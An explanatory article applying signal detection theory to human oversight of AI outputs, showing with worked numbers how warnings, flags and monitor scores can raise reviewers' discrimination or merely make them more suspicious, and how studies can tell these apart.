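# Do alerts help human reviewers tell good AI outputs from bad, or only make them more suspicious?

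## What is the difference between judging better and being more suspicious?

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of decisions people make on uncertain evidence, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or whether an AI system's answer contains a mistake. It separates discrimination, the ability to tell bad cases from good ones, from the criterion, the amount of evidence a person wants before calling a case bad. The distinction matters for supervising AI because reviewers, the people who decide whether an AI output is flawed, increasingly work with alerts. An alert is any message that something may be wrong, such as a general warning about a stream of outputs, a flag on one output, a score from an automated monitor or a written critique. An alert can increase the number of flaws caught either by helping reviewers see which outputs are flawed or just by making them reject more of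 everything.

Suppose a reviewer checks 200 AI outputs, 100 flawed and 100 sound, and rejects 77 of the flawed ones and 23 of the sound ones. (These numbers are invented but typical of a moderately hard task.) A manager then sends out a general warning that the system makes more mistakes than people think. In a second batch with the same mix, the reviewer rejects 89 flawed outputs and 40 sound ones.

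| | Flawed outputs (100) | Sound outputs (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer rejects | Hits: 77 before the warning, 89 after | False alarms: 23 before, 40 after |
| Reviewer accepts | Misses: 23 before, 11 after | Correct acceptances: 77 before, 60 after |

After the warning, the reviewer caught twelve more flaws but also rejected seventeen more sound outputs, so counting only the catches would overstate the benefit. Overall accuracy fell from 77 percent to 74.5 percent. A rejection became weaker evidence of a flaw (69 percent of rejected outputs were flawed, down from 77), while an acceptance became somewhat safer (15 percent of accepted outputs were flawed, down from 23). It is hard to tell from the table alone whether the reviewer now judges any better, but signal detection theory shows that the reviewer does not.

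### Two overlapping curves

Signal detection theory makes the simplifying assumption that an observer combines every clue into a single number, the strength of the evidence (Landy, *Signal Detection Theory*). For a reviewer of AI output, the clues might be an odd-looking citation or a step that does not quite follow. Flawed outputs give more evidence of a flaw on average, but the amount varies widely between outputs. Some sound outputs look suspicious because they contain a true but surprising statement, and some flawed ones show no sign of a problem.

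A plot of how often each strength of evidence occurs shows two bell curves, one for sound outputs and one, further to the right, for flawed outputs. In the standard version of the theory, both curves are normal distributions with the same spread. Where they overlap, a reviewer can't reliably sort the outputs, because the same evidence can come from either kind. The reviewer has to choose a cutoff, called the criterion, and reject whatever falls to the right of it. The hit rate, H, is the share of the flawed curve to the right of the criterion, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of the sound curve to the right of it.

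Discrimination, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. Nobody can look inside a reviewer's head and measure that distance directly, but the hit and false-alarm rates reveal it, through a function called z. The z of a proportion is the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the curve to its left, counted in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84 percent lies to the left of a point one standard deviation up, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. The two formulas are:

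d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

The second, c, gives the criterion's position relative to the midpoint between the two peaks. When c is zero, the reviewer favors neither accepting nor rejecting. A negative c means the criterion is lower and the reviewer is more suspicious, rejecting outputs on weaker evidence.

Before the warning, z(0.77) is 0.74 and z(0.23) is −0.74, so d' is 1.48 and c is 0. After the warning, z(0.89) is 1.23 and z(0.40) is −0.25, so d' is still 1.48, but c is −0.49. The warning shifted the criterion about half a standard deviation to the left without improving discrimination. We would expect this from a message that doesn't identify which outputs are bad, unless it also leads the reviewer to read more carefully. A flag on a single output can improve discrimination because it may carry information about that output.

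Suppose instead that the reviewer had gone from 77 hits and 23 false alarms to 89 hits and 11 false alarms. The reviewer would have caught as many flaws as after the warning, but d' would have risen to about 2.5 with c still at zero, which would mean the reviewer was judging better.

(The vocabulary is a nuisance here. Psychologists usually call d' "sensitivity", while in medicine the same word means the hit rate, which suspicion alone can raise.)

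### The curve that suspicion moves along

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows the same thing without bell curves. It plots the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis. A reviewer who accepts everything is at the bottom left corner, with no hits and no false alarms. A reviewer who rejects everything is at the top right, with all the hits and all the false alarms. A reviewer who rejects at random falls on the diagonal between those corners.

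A reviewer with a d' of 1.5 can operate at any point on a curve that bows above that diagonal. With a demanding criterion (c at +0.5), the reviewer catches 60 percent of flaws and wrongly rejects 11 percent of sound outputs. Relaxing the criterion to zero moves the point up and to the right, to the 77 and 23 percent of the example. Relaxing it further moves the point to 89 and 40 percent. The warning moved the reviewer along this curve, whereas better discrimination would have moved the reviewer to a higher curve, closer to the top left corner, where a perfect reviewer catches every flaw and rejects no sound outputs.

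The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes discrimination across all possible criteria. It runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination, and is about 0.86 for the reviewer in the example. Landy proves that the AUC is the probability of picking out the flawed output when shown one flawed and one sound output side by side, so this reviewer would be right about 86 percent of the time. The AUC also depends less on the assumption of equal bell curves. Wixted (2026) points out in *Signal Detection Theory* that real data often violate this assumption.

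Percentage correct mixes the two quantities. Wixted compares two people in a memory test who must say which faces they have seen before. The first recognises 84 percent of the old faces and wrongly calls 16 percent of the new ones old. For the second, those figures are 98 and 50 percent. Their accuracy is 84 and 74 percent, but both have a d' of 2.0. They tell old faces from new equally well, and the second person is less accurate because they say "old" much more readily.

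Counting only hits is even worse, because a reviewer who rejects everything gets full marks. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) conclude that tests of how well people check AI-assisted work must include true but surprising statements alongside the planted errors, and must penalize candidates who "correct" what was right.

Experiments can also find a shift in the criterion without a detectable change in discrimination. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to look at sets of 16 words and decide whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone and others had help from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. A hit meant correctly seeing a theme, so people with a lower criterion needed less evidence to say a theme was present. The three groups that received the AI's recommendations all had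 clearly lower criteria than the group without help, by 0.19 to 0.34. The type of help had no significant effect on discrimination (d'), though with only 20 decisions per person the study could have missed a modest change. People who knew more about the task discriminated better, but their knowledge had no effect on the criterion, so they seem to have been no better protected against the shift.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found suspicion like that in the opening example when it tested language models as reviewers. Five models checked restaurant recommendations, some with planted errors, and could always see the evidence that exposed each error. The experimenters varied how much detail the recommender gave about its own checking. In the most susceptible model, wrong rejections of correct recommendations rose from 58 to 96 percent as this account grew longer. Across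 all five models, reviewers already caught more than 99 percent of the planted errors, so greater suspicion could catch almost no more. The effect was concentrated in three open-weight models, and the two Claude Opus models barely changed. The result should not be applied to human reviewers, but it shows that a reviewer can catch nearly every error while also rejecting nearly all correct work.

### When more suspicion is the right response

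Being more suspicious can still be the right choice. The best criterion is not always zero, because it depends on how common flaws are and how much harm each kind of error does.

The reasoning, which Landy sets out in full, goes like this. Suppose that after reading an output the reviewer puts the chance of a flaw at q. If the reviewer rejects it, there is a chance q of a hit and a chance 1 − q of a false alarm. If the reviewer accepts it, there is a chance q of a miss and a chance 1 − q of a correct acceptance. Give each good result a value and each bad one a cost, and rejecting is the better bet when

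q × (value of hit + cost of miss) > (1 − q) × (value of correct acceptance + cost of false alarm)

The chance q itself depends on two things. One is the base rate, p, the share of outputs that are flawed. The other is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence at hand would be if the output were flawed than if it were sound. (On the graph, it is the height of the flawed curve at that point divided by the height of the sound curve.) By Bayes' rule, the odds of a flaw, q/(1 − q), equal the likelihood ratio times p/(1 − p). Put that into the inequality, rearrange, and the reviewer should reject whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds

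beta* = [(1 − p)/p] × [(value of correct acceptance + cost of false alarm)/(value of hit + cost of miss)]

To turn this into a position for the line, take the natural logarithm of beta* and divide by d'. That gives the best c.

In the opening example half the outputs are flawed, so the first bracket is 1. If errors in both directions matter equally, beta* is 1, the best c is 0, and the warning made the reviewer's decisions worse. If getting a flawed output right matters about twice as much as getting a sound one right, the best c is about −0.5, which is where the warning left the reviewer, so the same shift was ideal.

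The base rate can matter even more. If only 5 percent of outputs are flawed, 1,000 outputs contain 50 flawed ones. Moving from 77/23 to 89/40 then catches six more of them but wrongly flags about 160 more sound outputs, or roughly 27 for every extra catch. With equal stakes, beta* is 19 and the best c is almost +2. A reviewer using that criterion would catch only about 11 percent of the flawed outputs, which is the correct policy if a miss is no worse than a false alarm. Usually a miss is worse. If the stakes on a flawed output are 19 times as high as on a sound one, they offset the base rate and the best c returns to zero. If they are about 40 times as high, the best c is again the warned reviewer's −0.5.

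Landy's examples are airport baggage screeners and radiologists reading mammograms. Their targets are rare, which favors a high criterion, but a miss can be disastrous, which favors a low one. Landy reports that when base rates or payoffs become lopsided, people typically move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. If so, a general warning could be useful where flaws do serious harm and reviewers are not suspicious enough, but harmful where flaws are rare and minor and reviewers already reject too much.

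The best criterion also depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the person checking it. A simulation in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models taking advice as telling correct AI advice from incorrect. When the person and the AI are about equally accurate, a neutral criterion, which favors neither accepting nor rejecting advice, works best. When the AI is more accurate, people do better if they lean toward accepting its advice, but when the person is more accurate, that leaning can hurt. So a warning that works well for one system may be a bad policy for a more accurate successor, even if the reviewers have not changed.

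### From radar screens to the oversight of AI

The idea that perception is a noisy measurement goes back to Gustav Fechner, who founded psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli, in the nineteenth century. His subjects sometimes judged the lighter of two weights to be the heavier, and he treated these errors as data about random variation in the nervous system. The modern theory developed in the 1950s. According to Acoustics Today (2021), Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall of the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan worked out the mathematics of ideal detectors, and Spike Tanner applied it to the senses. A radar operator deciding whether a blip is an aircraft or noise faces an early version of the reviewer's problem. An operator who reports every blip will never miss a plane, but the reports won't help anyone tell planes from noise.

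David Green and John Swets turned the work into a general theory, and their 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* became its standard text. Swets also helped apply the theory to medical diagnosis. In *Better Decisions through Science*, written for a general audience, Swets, Dawes and Monahan distinguished two ways to improve a diagnosis: raise its accuracy, or choose a threshold that detects true cases without causing an unreasonable number of false alarms.

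Laws and guidelines in many countries call for human oversight that reliably reduces the risks of an AI system. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue that such oversight depends on detecting errors reliably, which makes it a signal detection task. Researchers can then ask whether anything in the task, the system or the person that might affect reviewers changes how well they detect errors or only how readily they report them.

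The question has practical importance in European law. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) see a considerable risk that companies will treat this as only a duty to notify, which would reduce the law to a general warning. They warn that such measures can make overseers discount AI outputs too heavily. They add that because oversight is meant to reduce risk, too much correction may suit its purpose better than too little, so providers may have a reason to encourage overcorrection. In the formula, this means putting a heavy weight on misses. That choice is defensible, but it should be made openly, with a count of the sound outputs lost as a result.

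Langer, Baum and Schlicker use the term "error" for unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. Sorting decisions into hits and false alarms requires knowing which outputs are flawed. Whether a date is wrong or a tumour was missed is usually a matter of fact, but they argue that judging unfairness requires first choosing a standard. Suppose a hiring tool considers 100 men and 100 women, among whom 30 men and 20 women are qualified, and shortlists exactly those 50 people. If the standard is equal shortlisting rates for men and women, the list is unfair, and a reviewer who rejects it scores a hit. If the standard is equal chances for equally qualified applicants, the list is fair, and the same rejection is a false alarm. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, note that the various definitions of fairness cannot all be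 satisfied at once, so testing cannot remove the need to choose.

People who look for unfairness also seem to bring their own standards. In *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026), the amount of harm caused by biased decisions had a small effect on how well observers could tell them from fair ones and a large effect on the observers' criterion. A further experiment linked the effect on the criterion to the standard of fairness that observers adopted. If an organisation does not tell its reviewers which standard to apply, a change in their rejections may reflect a change in what they count as unfair, and neither d' nor c can be taken at face value.

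## When can an alert improve discrimination?

A general warning, such as the manager's message about the AI system's mistakes, is the same whether the next output is flawed or sound. It may change how common the reviewer thinks flaws are. By Bayes' rule, such a change multiplies the reviewer's odds of a flaw by the same number for every output, so the outputs keep the same ranking from least to most suspicious. The ROC curve depends only on this ranking, so the warning doesn't change the curve.

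Flags help a reviewer tell flawed outputs from sound ones if they add to what the reviewer can already see and the reviewer gives them the right weight. Suppose a monitor, the automated system that produces the flags, flags 80 percent of flawed outputs and 20 percent of sound ones. A flag then multiplies the odds of a flaw by four (0.80/0.20), and the absence of a flag divides them by four. If two outputs looked equally suspicious to the reviewer and only one is flagged, its odds of a flaw are now 16 times the other's.

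General warnings can still help indirectly, by getting reviewers to work harder, pay attention at the right moment or look for a particular kind of flaw. There is good experimental evidence for the last of these, though from a much simpler task. In *Making the Invisible Visible*, Lupyan and Spivey (2010) asked people whether a letter had flashed briefly on a screen. On half the trials, people first heard the name of the letter that might appear. Hearing the name raised their sensitivity (d') from 1.8 to 2.1, even though it gave no clue to whether a letter would appear. In a follow-up, the name helped only when it matched the letter, so the benefit did not come simply from the sound making people more alert. "Watch for invented citations" also tells reviewers what to look for, so it has a better chance of improving their judgement than "this system makes mistakes" does.

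Attention alone can also improve discrimination, but perhaps only briefly. In *Retrospective auditory cues can improve detection of near-threshold visual targets*, a sound played 150 milliseconds before a faint image raised d' whether or not it matched the image, but a sound played 600 milliseconds before made no difference. This gives little reason to expect a warning in last month's training course to keep a reviewer alert today.

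### One reviewer with two criteria

Researchers developed the theory of alerts with cockpits and control rooms in mind. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) applied signal detection theory to people who work alongside automated alarms. Also in 1985, Robinson and Sorkin proposed the contingent criterion model, which *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) describes as the usual account of how people work with yes-or-no aids.

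In this model the monitor's verdict comes first. The reviewer then examines the output and weighs the evidence as before, but the criterion depends on the verdict, so rejecting a flagged output takes less evidence of a flaw than rejecting an unflagged one. Douer and Meyer (2019) explain why in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*. When the system is reliable, a real problem becomes more probable after an alarm and less probable without one.

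Suppose a reviewer has a d' of 1.5. Half the outputs are flawed, and misses and false alarms matter equally, so the reviewer's best criterion without alerts is zero. At the rates given above, the monitor's d' is z(0.80) − z(0.20), or about 1.68, which is slightly better than the reviewer's.

The formula for beta* also gives the best criterion for flagged outputs and for unflagged outputs if it uses the share of flawed outputs in each group instead of the overall base rate. Of the flagged outputs, 80 percent are flawed, so beta* is 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. Its natural logarithm is −1.39, and dividing by 1.5 gives a c of −0.92. Of the unflagged outputs, 20 percent are flawed, so beta* is 4 and c is +0.92.

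To get from the criteria to the rates we need Φ, which undoes z: Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve to the left of x. At criterion c, a reviewer rejects Φ(d'/2 − c) of the flawed outputs and Φ(−d'/2 − c) of the sound ones. For 100 flawed and 100 sound outputs, that gives:

| | Rejected among flagged | Rejected among unflagged | Rejected in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs | 76 of 80 | 9 of 20 | 85 of 100 |
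| Sound outputs | 11 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 15 of 100 |

The same calculation works for any monitor. If h is the monitor's hit rate and f its false-alarm rate, then

team H = h × (reviewer's hit rate on flagged items) + (1 − h) × (reviewer's hit rate on unflagged items)

team F = f × (reviewer's false-alarm rate on flagged items) + (1 − f) × (reviewer's false-alarm rate on unflagged items)

and team d' is z(team H) − z(team F). *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* sets out this derivation. Here team H is 0.85 and team F is 0.15, so team d' is about 2.06. The combination beats the reviewer's 1.5 and also the monitor's 1.68. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call this synergy, and they treat it as the most demanding standard of effective oversight.

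### Own discrimination and team discrimination

In this example, the alert raises team discrimination, measured on the final decisions over all outputs, from a d' of 1.5 to 2.06. The reviewer has not become better at examining outputs, because the reviewer's own discrimination, measured among outputs with the same alert status, is still 1.5. Among flagged outputs, the reviewer rejects 95 percent of the flawed ones and 57 percent of the sound ones, which gives a d' of 1.5. Among unflagged outputs, the reviewer rejects 43 percent of the flawed ones and 5 percent of the sound ones, which gives the same d'.

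Shifting the criterion after the general warning did not improve discrimination, but here a shift accounts for the whole improvement because the reviewer makes it item by item, in the direction of the flags. A study that reports "people only shifted their criterion when they saw a flag" may therefore be describing how a good flag should work.

The size of the shift matters, though it need not be exact:

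| How the reviewer responds | c if flagged / unflagged | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Team d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the flags | 0 / 0 | 77% | 23% | 1.50 |
| Shifts half as far as is best | −0.46 / +0.46 | 83% | 17% | 1.93 |
| Shifts by the best amount | −0.92 / +0.92 | 85% | 15% | 2.06 |
| Shifts twice as far as is best | −1.85 / +1.85 | 82% | 18% | 1.86 |
| Always follows the flags | no limit | 80% | 20% | 1.68 |
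| Shifts by 0.5 on random flags | −0.50 / +0.50 | 75% | 25% | 1.33 |

*Leaving money on the table (2025)* notes that people usually make too little use of aids like alerts. Even so, a shift half the ideal size gives roughly three quarters of the possible gain.

In the last row, by contrast, flags fall on half the outputs at random, and the reviewer takes them seriously. The reviewer's own discrimination is still 1.5, but the team does worse than the reviewer would alone, because moving the criterion at random has the same effect as adding noise to the evidence. The reviewer accepts some flawed outputs because they happened to have no flag and rejects some sound ones because they happened to have one.

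Even a somewhat informative monitor can make the team worse. Suppose it flags 60 percent of flawed outputs and 40 percent of sound ones, a d' of about 0.5. The best shift is then only 0.27, which barely raises team d', to 1.55. A reviewer who treats this monitor like the good one, and shifts by 0.92, ends up at 1.31. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) shows that this is a general risk with weak aids. Too much trust in one can make the team worse than the person working alone, while too little only wastes the aid. When the aid is much better than the person, the more harmful mistake is overruling it. In the paper's calculations, a person with a d' of 1 working with an aid whose d' is 2 can reach a team d' of only about 2.06, even with perfect weighting.

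Meyer and Kuchar also note that the best distance between the two criteria, measured as a difference in log beta, depends only on the monitor. Base rates and stakes move both criteria together. A reviewer should therefore move both criteria in the same direction in response to a general warning, but move them apart in response to a flag.

This matters when flaws are rare. If only 5 percent of outputs are flawed and errors in both directions still matter equally, a flag from the good monitor raises the chance of a flaw to just 17 percent. The best criterion for a flagged output is then about +1.04, so the reviewer should still want fairly strong evidence before rejecting it. For an unflagged output it is about +2.89. With the monitor, the best policy catches about 31 percent of the flaws instead of 11 percent, at a cost of roughly four more false alarms per 1,000 outputs. (Team d' is about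 1.94 here, slightly lower than before. The combined evidence does not form two equal bell curves, so team d' depends somewhat on the criteria.)

### Agreement is a poor guide

In the half-flawed example, a reviewer with the best criteria agrees with the monitor on about 88 percent of outputs. Douer and Meyer offer a better measure of rubber-stamping than this agreement rate. They take the uncertainty that remains in the reviewer's decision once the monitor's verdict is known and divide it by the decision's total uncertainty, measuring both with Shannon's entropy. The result runs from 0, when the monitor settles every decision, to 1, when the reviewer's decisions are unrelated to the monitor's verdicts. For this reviewer it is about 0.54, so more than half of what determines a decision comes from the reviewer, despite the high agreement.

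The pattern of criteria can also mislead. Bartlett and McCarley point out that any strategy that makes people tend to agree with an aid will lower the measured criterion on flagged items. For example, a reviewer who copies the monitor on a random half of outputs and ignores it on the other half will reject flagged outputs more readily. Within the flagged group, the copied decisions are the same for flawed and sound outputs, so they don't help tell the two apart, and measured own discrimination falls from 1.5 to about 0.92. Team d' is only 1.59. The reviewer is as good at judging outputs as before but now judges only half of them. When own discrimination drops after a monitor is introduced, it's worth checking whether reviewers have stopped examining some outputs before concluding that they have become worse at judging the ones they do examine.

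A simple rule also brings team d' close to the best, at about 1.99. The reviewer works without seeing the flags, and the organisation rejects an output if either the reviewer or the monitor would. But this rule rejects 38 percent of sound outputs as well as 95 percent of flawed ones. The team discriminates well but is also quick to reject, which is acceptable only for some tasks.

### The most a monitor can add

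A flag discards information because an output that barely crosses the monitor's cutoff gets the same flag as one far beyond it. If the monitor instead reports a graded score, the reviewer can adjust their judgment slightly for a middling score and a lot for an extreme one.

There is a neat way to see how much this could help. Plot each output as a point, with the reviewer's evidence on the horizontal axis and the monitor's score on the vertical axis, both in standard deviations. The sound outputs form one round cloud and the flawed outputs form another. The centres are d'1 apart horizontally and d'2 apart vertically. The best possible decision uses the straight-line distance between them, which by Pythagoras is

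√(d'1² + d'2²)

With a d' of 1.5 for the reviewer and 1.68 for the monitor, the highest possible combined d' is about 2.25. To reach it, the reviewer has to multiply each piece of evidence by its source's d' and add the results. Weighting both equally would barely lower the combined d', because the two are about equally good. With the weak monitor (d' of 0.5), equal weighting would give 1.41, less than the reviewer alone, while correct weighting would give 1.58.

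For yes-or-no flags, Meyer and Kuchar fitted an approximation to the best achievable team d':

√(d'1² + d'2² − 0.3 × d'1 × d'2)

This gives about 2.08 for the worked example, close to the 2.06 calculated directly. A perfect user of graded scores would therefore gain about 0.2 over a perfect user of flags, much less than the gain from having a competent monitor at all.

These numbers all assume that the monitor and the reviewer make independent errors. The clouds are round only if the flawed outputs that the reviewer finds hard are no harder than usual for the monitor, and the same is true of sound outputs. Meyer and Kuchar warn that a person and an aid often receive related information, which lowers the benefit. A monitor that receives the same information as the reviewer and makes the same errors adds nothing, however high its d'.

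A score that shows when to trust a verdict can also help a reviewer more than a more accurate verdict would. *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity Improves AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) models a person who sees an AI's answer and its confidence and must choose between that answer and their own. Suppose the person is right 70 percent of the time. By the paper's formula, an AI that is right 75 percent of the time, but whose confidence barely separates its right answers from its wrong ones (an AUC of 0.6), brings the pair to 76 percent. An AI that is right only 70 percent of the time, but whose confidence is more informative (an AUC of 0.8), brings the pair to 79 percent.

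### Three ways to help the reviewer see more

So far, the reviewer's two bell curves have stayed fixed. This matches Meyer and Kuchar's explicit assumption that an alert does not change the evidence the person gets from the item. Real alerts often do change it, by pointing to a place, supplying evidence or an argument, or prompting a longer look. A single alert can do several of these things. For example, Gaube and colleagues' framework includes a tool for head scans that highlights suspect regions and also gives a probability of bleeding. When an alert changes the evidence in these ways, the reviewer's own discrimination rises too, on top of anything the team gains from the flags. An experiment has to add the parts of an alert one at a time to find out which one helps.

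An alert can improve discrimination by pointing to where a flaw might be. A reviewer who doesn't know where to look has to check everything, and every part of a sound output is another chance for a false alarm. *Visual Clutter Causes High-Magnitude Errors* explains the effect of clutter on visual search in a similar way, since observers must monitor every item that could be the target and each one adds noise.

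Suppose an AI's argument has ten steps, at most one of which is wrong, and the reviewer can judge each step with a d' of 2. The reviewer rejects the argument if any step looks bad enough. To wrongly reject no more than 20 percent of sound arguments, the reviewer must require such strong evidence of an error that they catch only 59 percent of flawed ones. If a mark reliably showed which step to check, the same reviewer could catch 88 percent without wrongly rejecting any more sound arguments.

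*Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew, 2024) tested marks that show people where to look. Its 163 participants searched for a slightly off-centre T among Ls in a noisy image. For some of them, a red circle surrounded the T in three quarters of the images that contained a T. Their discrimination (d') was 2.87, against 2.12 for people who saw no circles. Some of that gain came from the circle's presence rather than its location, because every image with a T had a circle somewhere, but only half of the images without a T did. Among images with a circle, where its presence gave no clue, the average hit rate was 78 percent and the false-alarm rate 4 percent, a d' of roughly 2.5. That is still above 2.12, which suggests that people saw more because they knew where to look.

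When the circle surrounded the wrong letter, people found the T only 42 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for people without circles. People who had learned that the circles were usually helpful also gave up sooner on images with no T, answering in about 3.3 seconds when a circle was present, compared with 4.4 seconds in the group without circles. Circles that were usually wrong had neither effect. A pointer can therefore improve discrimination at the marked spot while reducing it everywhere else, and an average over all items does not show the loss.

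Researchers can test for this route by giving everyone the same flags, adding the location for only some people, and comparing the two groups' own discrimination. They should also measure it separately at marked and unmarked places. *Sensory and decisional components of endogenous attention are dissociable* shows how to do this for simple visual changes. In its experiments, a change was much more likely at one location than elsewhere. The paper estimates discrimination and criterion for each location, because people may see better at a cued spot or may merely be readier to report something there. Meyer and Kuchar describe a related 1977 experiment by Murrell, in which people searched 16 lines, in four groups of four, for one that was longer than the rest. Some cues indicated only that a long line might be present, and others indicated the group. People responded to both kinds of cue but benefited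 only from those that indicated the group.

An alert may help reviewers tell good outputs from bad if it supplies evidence or an argument. A flag with the comment "the cited study had 40 patients, not 400" gives the reviewer something to check, which should improve discrimination if checking is easier than finding the error unaided. But an argument can also persuade without informing, and the monitor's false flags will come with arguments too.

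To test whether arguments improve discrimination, researchers can attach them to a random half of the flags, including false ones, and compare decisions on flagged outputs only. On a bare flag, the reviewer rejects 95 percent of flawed outputs and 57 percent of sound ones, which gives a d' of 1.5 for the reviewer's own discrimination. If arguments change these rates to 97 and 30 percent, d' rises to about 2.4, because reviewers can now see which flags are mistaken. If the rates become 98 and 71 percent, d' is still 1.5 and the arguments have only made reviewers more suspicious. Reviewers reject flawed outputs at about the same rate in both cases, so the difference shows up in how often they reject sound ones.

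Explanations that come with a recommendation give some reason for concern. In Benk and Miller's word-theme experiment, the criterion dropped most when people received a recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty. Another group could explore the evidence but received no recommendation. Their criterion did not differ significantly from that of people working alone, and their discrimination improved the most between training and test. But they had no significant overall advantage, so the experiment is only a hint that evidence without a recommendation might work better.

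**Prompting a longer look.** An alert may make the reviewer reread the output. If the second look gave evidence as good as the first and independent of it, d' would rise from 1.5 to 2.12 by the Pythagorean formula. But reviewers repeat many of their mistakes on a second look, so the gain will usually be smaller.

Response times help to reveal this route. Evidence accumulation models treat a decision as a running tally that moves toward "accept" or "reject" until it reaches a boundary. *What can evidence accumulation modelling tell us about human social cognition?* explains that the drift rate is how fast good evidence comes in, the threshold is how much evidence a person wants before giving either answer, and the starting point reflects a lean toward one answer before any evidence arrives. (The starting point, rather than the threshold, is closer to the criterion c, which concerns the balance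 between the two answers.) A reviewer who was merely suspicious would start nearer to "reject". One who took a longer look would have a higher threshold, and would be slower and more accurate. A useful pointer or argument should raise the drift rate, so that the reviewer is more accurate without needing more time.

The models can detect such differences. In *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition*, people made the same kind of judgement under different instructions, and the estimated boundary was 1.29 when they were told to be fast and 1.63 when they were told to be accurate. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* applied a related model to medical advice and estimated that people needed slightly more evidence before agreeing with advice from an AI than from a human.

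Longer review times are weak evidence of better discrimination, since people can spend longer on an item without learning more from it. Benk and Miller's participants took 48.5 seconds per decision when they explored evidence for themselves and 28.9 seconds when they saw only a recommendation, but the difference in d' was not significant. Comparing reviewers' own discrimination on flagged and unflagged items is more informative. Meyer and Kuchar cite an experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto whose data suggested that people may have different ROC curves when an alert is present and when it is absent, possibly because an alert makes them collect evidence more carefully.

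An experimenter can test whether extra time explains the improvement by fixing how long reviewers spend on each item. If an alert improves reviewers' own discrimination when they can take as long as they like, but not when everyone must spend the same time on each item, the extra time caused the improvement. If the alert still helps when the time is fixed, it led reviewers to use that time better. The difference matters to an organisation with a fixed number of reviewers, because spending longer on flagged outputs leaves less time for the rest, including any flawed ones the monitor missed.

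## How can a study tell the two effects apart?

The simplest test of an alert is to count how many flaws reviewers catch with and without it, but that count can also rise if the alert only makes them more suspicious. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2024), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, describe an experiment in which people watched a video about a manipulative technique and then had to name the technique used in a statement. The video helped, but every statement was manipulative, so the experiment could not show whether the video also made people see manipulation where there was none.

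### Why subtraction fails

An obvious repair is to subtract the false-alarm rate from the hit rate. A reviewer who rejects everything then scores zero, which seems to remove the reward for suspicion. But the score still depends on the criterion, as it does for this reviewer with a d' of 1.5 (the differences use unrounded rates):

| Criterion (c) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Difference | Percent correct, if half are flawed |
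|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 68 |
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 77 |
| −1 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 68 |

Discrimination is the same in every row, but a warning that moved this reviewer from +1 to 0 would raise the difference by half and look like a large improvement in judgment. A warning that moved them from 0 to −1 would seem to do equally large harm.

Subtracting the rejection rate for good outputs from the rate for bad ones would work if reviewers either recognised an output as good or bad or guessed, but evidence of a flaw usually comes in degrees. Suppose a reviewer recognises 40 percent of outputs with certainty and guesses on the rest. Guessing "reject" more often raises both rates equally, so the difference stays at 0.40. Brady, Robinson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Measuring memory is harder than you think* that both the difference score and percent correct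 depend on recognition being all-or-none.

Collecting more data makes the problem worse. Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein, in *Stop using d′ and start using da*, review simulations in which two conditions differ only in the criterion. With more participants or trials, common measures showed a false difference in discrimination more often, in some cases every time.

Many experiments ask for ratings instead of a yes or no, and compare the mean rating of true items with the mean rating of false ones. Higham and colleagues show that this has a similar flaw. In their model, people rate the reliability of news from 1 to 7, using six cutoffs to divide the evidence into seven ratings. True and fake news are one standard deviation apart throughout, and only the cutoffs move:

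| Where the cutoffs are | Mean, true news | Mean, fake news | Difference | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly, 1 standard deviation apart | 4.50 | 3.50 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| At the midpoint and above, 0.5 apart | 2.75 | 1.56 | 1.18 | 0.72 |
| Bunched around the midpoint, 0.2 apart | 5.09 | 2.91 | 2.18 | 0.74 |

When a reviewer's cutoffs between ratings are widely spaced, one standard deviation of evidence changes a rating by about one point. When the cutoffs are close together, the same amount of evidence can move a rating from 1 to 7, so reviewers who prefer extreme ratings seem to discriminate twice as well.

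The suspicious raters in the middle row are the ones who could mislead a researcher studying warnings. They rate true news 1.75 points lower than the raters in the top row do, and fake news 1.94 points lower, so the researcher could easily conclude that a warning had made people doubt fake news in particular. Higham and colleagues found this pattern in data on *Bad News*, an online game meant to protect players against fake news. After the game, players were more suspicious and the gap between their mean ratings of true and fake news was larger, but the AUC had barely changed, from 0.82 to 0.83. However, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, by Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, found better discrimination across 33 experiments on such games and videos.

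### From ratings to an ROC curve

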